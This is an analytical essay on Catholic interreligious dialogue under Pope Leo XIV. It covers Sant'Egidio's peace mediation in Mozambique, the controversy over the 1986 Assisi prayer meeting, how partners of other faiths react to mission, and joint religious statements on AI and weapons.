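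Renamo was harder to reach. In 1988 Gonçalves travelled secretly into the bush to meet its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, who came from the same part of the country and spoke the same language. Other Mozambican church leaders, including Protestants, met Renamo in Kenya the following year.

The first direct talks between Mozambique's government and Renamo began in July 1990 at Sant'Egidio's headquarters, a former convent in Rome. The government called Renamo bandits and did not want to recognise it, while Renamo wanted to be treated as an equal. Because the host was a religious community, the two sides could meet without settling that dispute. At the end of the first meeting, both delegations described themselves as members of the same Mozambican family.

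The talks eventually had four mediators: Gonçalves, Sant'Egidio's founder Andrea Riccardi, the Roman priest (now cardinal) Matteo Zuppi, and Mario Raffaelli, a politician who represented the Italian government. They started with what the two sides could accept. In December 1990 the two sides agreed to a limited truce along two transport corridors, and they later reached agreements on political parties, elections and a joint army. Frelimo's President Joaquim Chissano and Dhlakama signed the full peace agreement on 4 October 1992, after twenty-seven months of talks.

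The mediators had patience and both sides' trust, but no soldiers and little money. Italy paid many of the costs, and donors funded Renamo's conversion into a political party. The UN sent several thousand peacekeepers, who oversaw the disarming of fighters before the 1994 elections. Outside events also helped. The Cold War had ended, South Africa was giving up apartheid, and a severe drought left both armies struggling to feed themselves.

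The war would probably have ended at some point anyway, but exhausted armies can go on fighting for years if neither side trusts anyone enough to start talking. The peace mostly held for two decades. Renamo took up arms again on a smaller scale in 2013, and the two sides signed another agreement in 2019.

Frelimo and Renamo fought over power, which can be shared out in parliamentary seats and army posts. Mozambique therefore doesn't show that religious mediators can end a religious war, which by Svensson's findings is harder to settle. In the north of the country, insurgents linked to the Islamic State have been fighting in the name of Islamic law since 2017, and a Catholic community in Rome has far less to offer them.

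Sant'Egidio also tried to mediate a conflict in which religion was at stake. In January 1995, Algerian opposition parties, including the banned Islamic Salvation Front, met at its headquarters and signed a joint platform for ending Algeria's civil war. They renounced violence as a way of gaining or keeping power and accepted elections. The Algerian government, which had stayed away, rejected the platform outright, and the killing went on for years. Getting the Front to sign was an achievement, but a mediator can't make peace when only one side takes part in the talks.

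### Do the meetings only gather people who already agree?

Critics of Assisi can argue that interreligious appeals have not stopped wars. At the Colosseum in October 2022, Francis and other religious leaders signed an appeal for an immediate universal ceasefire, which L'Osservatore Romano's *A universal cease-fire at once* (2022) printed in full, but the war in Ukraine continued. A year before the 2026 meeting, InfoVaticana's *The Pope urges to “dare for peace”* (2025) quoted Leo as saying that the world seemed to have taken the opposite direction from the one John Paul II set in 1986.

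The objection is mostly right about the appeals themselves. A declaration that no war is holy is easy to sign for people who already believe it. Kirill would have much more to lose by signing, and he is the one whose signature could matter. When he asked for a Christmas truce in January 2023, Putin announced one the same day. Ukraine dismissed it as a trick and the shooting hardly stopped, but no participant at Assisi could have obtained even that from the Kremlin. Kirill's closeness to the state gives him influence over it, but is also a large part of why he doesn't use that influence to oppose the war.

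That criticism is a weaker argument against holding the meetings at all. The peace talks in Mozambique depended on friendships that had existed for over a decade before anyone needed them, and nobody can build such friendships in the week a war breaks out. Yearly gatherings are one way to maintain them. They can also support a priest or imam who is under pressure at home to bless a war and wants to show that refusing isn't treason. No one seems to have counted how often the gatherings do either.

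A better test of such meetings would be whom the organisers invite. In paragraph 224 of the encyclical, Leo wants diplomats to talk to all parties, including those whom others find inconvenient or refuse to recognise. Sant'Egidio did that with Renamo, which was known for committing atrocities. Organisers of interreligious dialogue who followed the same rule would seek out clergy who preach that their war is holy, and accept the criticism that followed. Francis tried this with Kirill in a video call in March 2022. He later told an Italian newspaper that Kirill had spent twenty minutes reading out justifications for the war, and that he had replied that the two of them were not clerics of the state.

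## Does dialogue with other religions weaken the Church's mission?

Some Catholics would object to interreligious meetings even if the meetings prevented wars. They fear that when a pope prays for peace beside a rabbi, an imam and a monk, onlookers will conclude that one religion is as good as another and see little reason to preach the Gospel. Leo XIV answered them near the start of his address to the plenary, before he mentioned weapons or AI. His answer is sound as Catholic theology, but it may trouble people of other faiths, who might not want to join a dialogue meant to lead them to Christ.

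Leo probably began there because he was speaking to bishops and Catholic advisers who have to defend dialogue at home, after an autumn in which Catholics had argued about it in public. He also derives "unarmed and disarming peace" from the risen Christ, so he sees preaching Christ and working for peace as belonging together.

### The argument in the address

InfoVaticana published a Spanish translation of the speech, and Catholic Culture quoted the English version. Leo's reasoning goes roughly like this:

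1. God wants everyone to be saved and to know the truth (1 Timothy 2:4).
2. This plan reaches its fullness in Jesus, who calls himself "the way, the truth, and the life" (John 14:6).
3. The Church can recognise "seeds of the Word" in other religious traditions, and rejects nothing that is true and holy in them.
4. Dialogue with their followers is therefore an expression of the Church's mission to evangelize, that is, to make Christ known by word and example.
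5. So dialogue, rightly understood, neither compromises the Gospel nor weakens the mission.

"The Word" in the third step is Christ. In the second century Justin Martyr, a Christian philosopher, argued that Greek thinkers who had lived by reason already had a share in Christ. *Ad gentes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's decree on missionary activity, took up the image in section 11, which asked Christians to know the traditions of the people they live among and to gladly and reverently uncover the seeds hidden there. The image is generous, but a Buddhist might find it condescending, since it credits Christ with whatever is true in Buddhism.

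The fourth step comes from section 55 of *Redemptoris missio*, John Paul II's 1990 encyclical on mission. He wrote that dialogue is part of the evangelizing mission and doesn't conflict with proclamation, the explicit announcement of Christ, but that Catholics must not confuse the two or treat them as interchangeable. Similarly, nurses in a Catholic hospital may work there because of their faith and hope that patients notice it, but they don't treat patients in order to baptise them.

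In the English version, the Church's mission "consists in bringing others to an encounter with the Lord". InfoVaticana's summary applies that phrase to dialogue instead, which would make every conversation with a Muslim an attempt to convert him. The English version fits *Redemptoris missio* much better.

Leo's conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "rightly understood". A dialogue that watered down the Gospel would not count as rightly understood, so the conclusion is close to true by definition. His critics mostly worry about actual meetings and what people conclude from them.

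### What happened at Assisi in 1986

The meeting critics mention most is John Paul II's 1986 day of prayer at Assisi, which about 160 religious leaders attended. Delegations first prayed separately around the town, some in Catholic churches. They then gathered outside the Basilica of Saint Francis, where each tradition prayed in turn while the others listened in silence. Buddhists placed a statue of the Buddha on the altar of the church of San Pietro, a detail that InfoVaticana's *Koovakad sitúa Asís 1986 en el magisterio ordinario* (2026) attributes to the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister. Critics have cited the incident ever since.

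*Kardynał z Watykanu krytykuje tych, którym nie podobało się spotkanie w Asyżu* (2026), published by the Polish traditionalist site PCh24.pl, gives a typical version of the objection, arguing that putting the pope in one row with followers of other religions can lead people to think that truth is everywhere. Critics can cite Pius XI, who in *Mortalium animos* (1928) told Catholics not to support interreligious congresses, which he said rested on the false opinion that all religions are more or less good and praiseworthy. His tone is hard to reconcile with Leo's in October 2025, when Leo asked Catholics to see "in every sincere religious search, a reflection of the one divine Mystery", according to InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV in the general audience* (2025).

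Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, the French founder of the traditionalist Society of Saint Pius X, took the objection furthest. He counted Assisi among the signs that led him to consecrate four bishops without the pope's permission on 30 June 1988. The Vatican declared him excommunicated for the consecrations, not for criticising Assisi.

Some evidence suggests that many Catholics do think as the critics fear. In a 2008 Pew Research Center survey, 79% of American Catholics said that many religions can lead to eternal life. But 83% of mainline Protestants and 57% of evangelicals agreed, and neither group follows the pope's teaching. Living among friendly neighbours of other faiths probably explains more of this than a one-day gathering in Umbria does.

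The survey answer isn't plainly heretical either. The Church teaches that people who don't know Christ through no fault of their own can be saved, though always through him. PCh24.pl says that salvation comes only through the Catholic Church, an old formula that Rome still accepts. But in 1949, well before the Council, Rome rejected the reading that only Catholics can be saved.

### How Rome answered

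John Paul II addressed the objection at Assisi, telling the leaders that he was not seeking a religious consensus or making a concession to relativism, the view that no religion is truer than another. His defenders said that people came together to pray, but did not pray together. In a speech to the Curia that December, the pope said that the Holy Spirit prompts every authentic prayer and is mysteriously present in every human heart. On that view, a Hindu's prayer can be authentic even if Hinduism as a whole is not true.

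*Dominus Iesus* (2000), a declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office under Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, gave the bluntest answer. It states that followers of other religions can receive God's grace, but that objectively they are in a "gravely deficient situation" compared with those in the Church, who have the fullness of the means of salvation. It adds that equality in dialogue refers to the participants' dignity as persons, not to their doctrines. John Paul approved the text in unusually strong terms.

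Ratzinger had reservations about Assisi too. He stayed away in 1986 and later criticised the day as open to misreading, but he went to the 2002 gathering and did not reject all prayer of this kind. As Benedict XVI he held his own meeting there in 2011, invited non-believers, and left out the public prayers. His record is good evidence that a Catholic can support the purpose of Assisi and still dislike the format.

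### Koovakad's claim

Koovakad reopened the argument in a lecture at the Antonianum on 7 October 2026, when he classed the 1986 meeting as ordinary teaching. Ordinary teaching is what popes and bishops teach without issuing a solemn definition. Catholics owe it assent, so his claim made disagreement harder to justify.

He based this on section 223 of *Magnifica humanitas*. But as InfoVaticana points out, Leo mentions the "spirit of Assisi" only in a footnote to that section. Leo cites it as evidence that believers can return to sources with no place for "sacralized hatred", and does not mention the date or format of the 1986 meeting.

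Koovakad also said that "integrist" circles had made Assisi one of the reasons for a schismatic break. PCh24.pl reported this as an accusation against the critics in general. In InfoVaticana's more careful account, he separately mentioned those who feared syncretism, the blending of religions, and who still do. The remark was still sensitive because on 1 July the Society of Saint Pius X had again consecrated bishops without permission, at Écône in Switzerland. The next day, the Vatican's doctrinal office declared the six bishops who took part excommunicated and the Society in schism.

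In InfoVaticana's *Si Asís es magisterio ordinario, el sínodo del cadáver también* (2026), Carlos Balén replies that a day of prayer is an act of government, not a doctrine, and that popes can get such acts wrong. He compares it to the trial of 897, at which Pope Stephen VI had a predecessor's corpse dug up and condemned it. If a later pope's approval turns an event into teaching, Balén writes, then that trial is also teaching, because Sergius III upheld the verdict.

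Balén is right about the distinction, but his example is unfair to Assisi. In the main text of his 1990 encyclical *Redemptoris missio* (section 29), John Paul II wrote that he had intended the meeting to confirm his conviction about the Holy Spirit and prayer. Koovakad would have had a better case if he had cited that passage instead of a footnote from 2026. Even so, it would make only the conviction a matter of teaching, and Catholics could still think it was a mistake to let anyone put a Buddha on an altar.

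### What the other side hears

No Jewish, Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist leader appears to have responded publicly to Leo's November address, but earlier disputes give a fairly good idea of what they might object to.

The closest parallel is a 2009 dispute between the American bishops and Jewish organisations. In June the bishops published a note saying that Catholics in dialogue always give witness to Christ, and that this implicitly invites everyone to follow him. Major Jewish organisations, some of them Orthodox, replied that they could not take part on those terms. In October the bishops deleted the passage and promised that the Church would never use Jewish-Catholic dialogue as a disguised invitation to baptism. Jews have particular reason for concern because medieval rulers made their ancestors sit through Christian sermons and sometimes forced them to choose between baptism and exile.

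When Benedict XVI baptised the Egyptian-born journalist Magdi Allam at the televised Easter Vigil in 2008, Muslims complained about the publicity. Aref Ali Nayed, a Libyan theologian taking part in a new dialogue with the Vatican, said it had turned a personal act into a triumphalist tool. He did not dispute Allam's right to convert. A Catholic-Muslim forum still met in Rome that November, as planned.

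John Paul II ran into similar trouble in India in November 1999. Before he arrived, the Hindu teacher Swami Dayananda Saraswati argued in an open letter to him that conversion is a form of violence. In Delhi the pope said he hoped for a "great harvest of faith" in Asia, and a day later he met leaders of other religions. In Sri Lanka in 1995, leading Buddhist monks had boycotted a meeting with him because he had written that Buddhism is largely an atheistic system. They felt he had misdescribed their religion, a complaint more about honesty and knowledge than about mission.

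In most of these cases the partners already knew that Catholics believe Christ saves everyone. They objected when a Catholic treated them merely as potential converts or seemed to have a second purpose for the meeting. Muslims also have a duty to invite people to their faith, so a Muslim leader has little reason to object to a bishop hoping for converts unless the bishop hides it.

Leo seems aware of the problem. In October 2025 he told an audience that included representatives of other religions that dialogue is "not a tactic or a tool, but a way of life" (Holy See (2025)). His statement to the Catholics at the plenary was slightly weaker: dialogue should not be *only* a tactic or an instrument. Someone from another faith who compared the two statements might wonder about the word "only", though it may be an accident of drafting.

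### *A Journey of Hope*

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and two other dicasteries issued a note on 16 September, the Vatican's latest attempt to reassure both sides. Leo had approved it on 22 June. In the introduction, the dicasteries ask how Catholics can reconcile "fidelity to Christian identity" with openness to others.

The Vatican tries to reassure worried Catholics by repeating that dialogue is part of the Church's evangelizing mission and must avoid relativism and syncretism. InfoVaticana's *Nueva nota vaticana sobre Nostra aetate* (2026) reports that the Vatican calls God's covenant with the Jewish people irrevocable but denies that it creates a second way of salvation beside Christ. The Vatican also addresses everyone else's concerns by asking Catholics to abandon "the logic of defensiveness, hostility, or conquest". The Catholic Herald's *Vatican text praises 60 years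 of ecumenism and ‘new ethic of dialogue’* reports that the Vatican rules out "one great world religion" out of respect for oneself and for others.

The note did not satisfy critics such as Joseph Strickland, the former bishop of Tyler, Texas, who asked Catholics to "reject and repudiate" its passage on proselytism, according to InfoVaticana's *La Civiltà Cattolica comenta la nota vaticana sobre Nostra aetate* (2026). In it, the dicasteries wrote that it no longer makes sense to regard proselytism as the only way of relating to others. This claim is modest, since it leaves room for seeking converts alongside other kinds of contact. But Strickland had some excuse for reading it as a retreat from seeking converts, because many people use "proselytism" for any attempt to win them, while the Vatican now usually means pressure or trickery.

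Catholic Culture's *New Vatican Note proclaims success of dialogue* makes a better criticism. It counts 129 uses of "dialogue" in 60 paragraphs and suggests that readers could conclude that friendly relations are the Church's final goal. It favours discussions that form real friendships and so open people's hearts to the Gospel. That would reassure a traditional Catholic, but it is very close to what the Jewish organisations refused in 2009. No wording can satisfy both those who want friendship to serve conversion and those who would leave the dialogue for that reason.

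### Whether both aims can work in practice

Catholics can pursue both dialogue and mission if they admit that they hope for conversions and don't make the shared work depend on them. A useful test is whether they would continue the work if nobody ever converted. The dicastery passes this test in at least one case, because its Nostra Aetate Foundation funds a program that would make little sense as a way to gain converts. The foundation gives scholarships to young people of other faiths who want to study Christianity in Rome, and they then go home and return to dialogue work, according to Exaudi (2026).

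The Church's dialogue partners also keep coming back. In May 2026 Leo received Prince Hassan bin Talal of Jordan and other participants in the eighth colloquium between the dicastery and Jordan's Royal Institute for Inter-Faith Studies (Leo XIV (2026), in *Greeting of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants*). Such partners have presumably read what the Church teaches about Christ, and being open about that teaching may even help. Koovakad said in 2025 that meeting other believers is "also a moment to explain our faith", according to Catholic World Report. On 28 November, two days after the plenary closed, Leo told a conference on Saint Augustine that differences between religions "must not be toned down", according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV recuerda que las diferencias entre religiones «no deben atenuarse»* (2026).

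Joint work on war and AI needs even less agreement. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that when people of opposed beliefs drew up a list of human rights in the 1940s, they could agree on the rights provided nobody asked them why. Religious leaders could agree in the same way on a rule that a person must judge each human target before a weapon strikes. A Catholic might defend the rule by appealing to conscience, a Jew by appealing to the image of God in every person, and a Buddhist, who needn't believe in a creator, by appealing to compassion.

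They have already managed something like this for AI in general. The *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020, sets out broad principles such as transparency and responsibility. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and leaders of other religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed it at Hiroshima in July 2024. None of them had to settle whether Christ is the only redeemer in order to sign. The Vatican's co-organisers at Hiroshima included a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and a Muslim peace forum from Abu Dhabi, nine months into the war in Gaza.

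The *Rome Call* has no specific rule for weapons, and its broad principles are easy to sign. A demand to ban particular systems would be riskier for signatories who live in countries that build them. In Indian states with laws against certain conversions, opponents could also accuse a Hindu leader who signed of helping missionaries. The dicastery could lower that risk by drafting the text with its partners from the beginning and discussing the theology of evangelization only in its own meetings.
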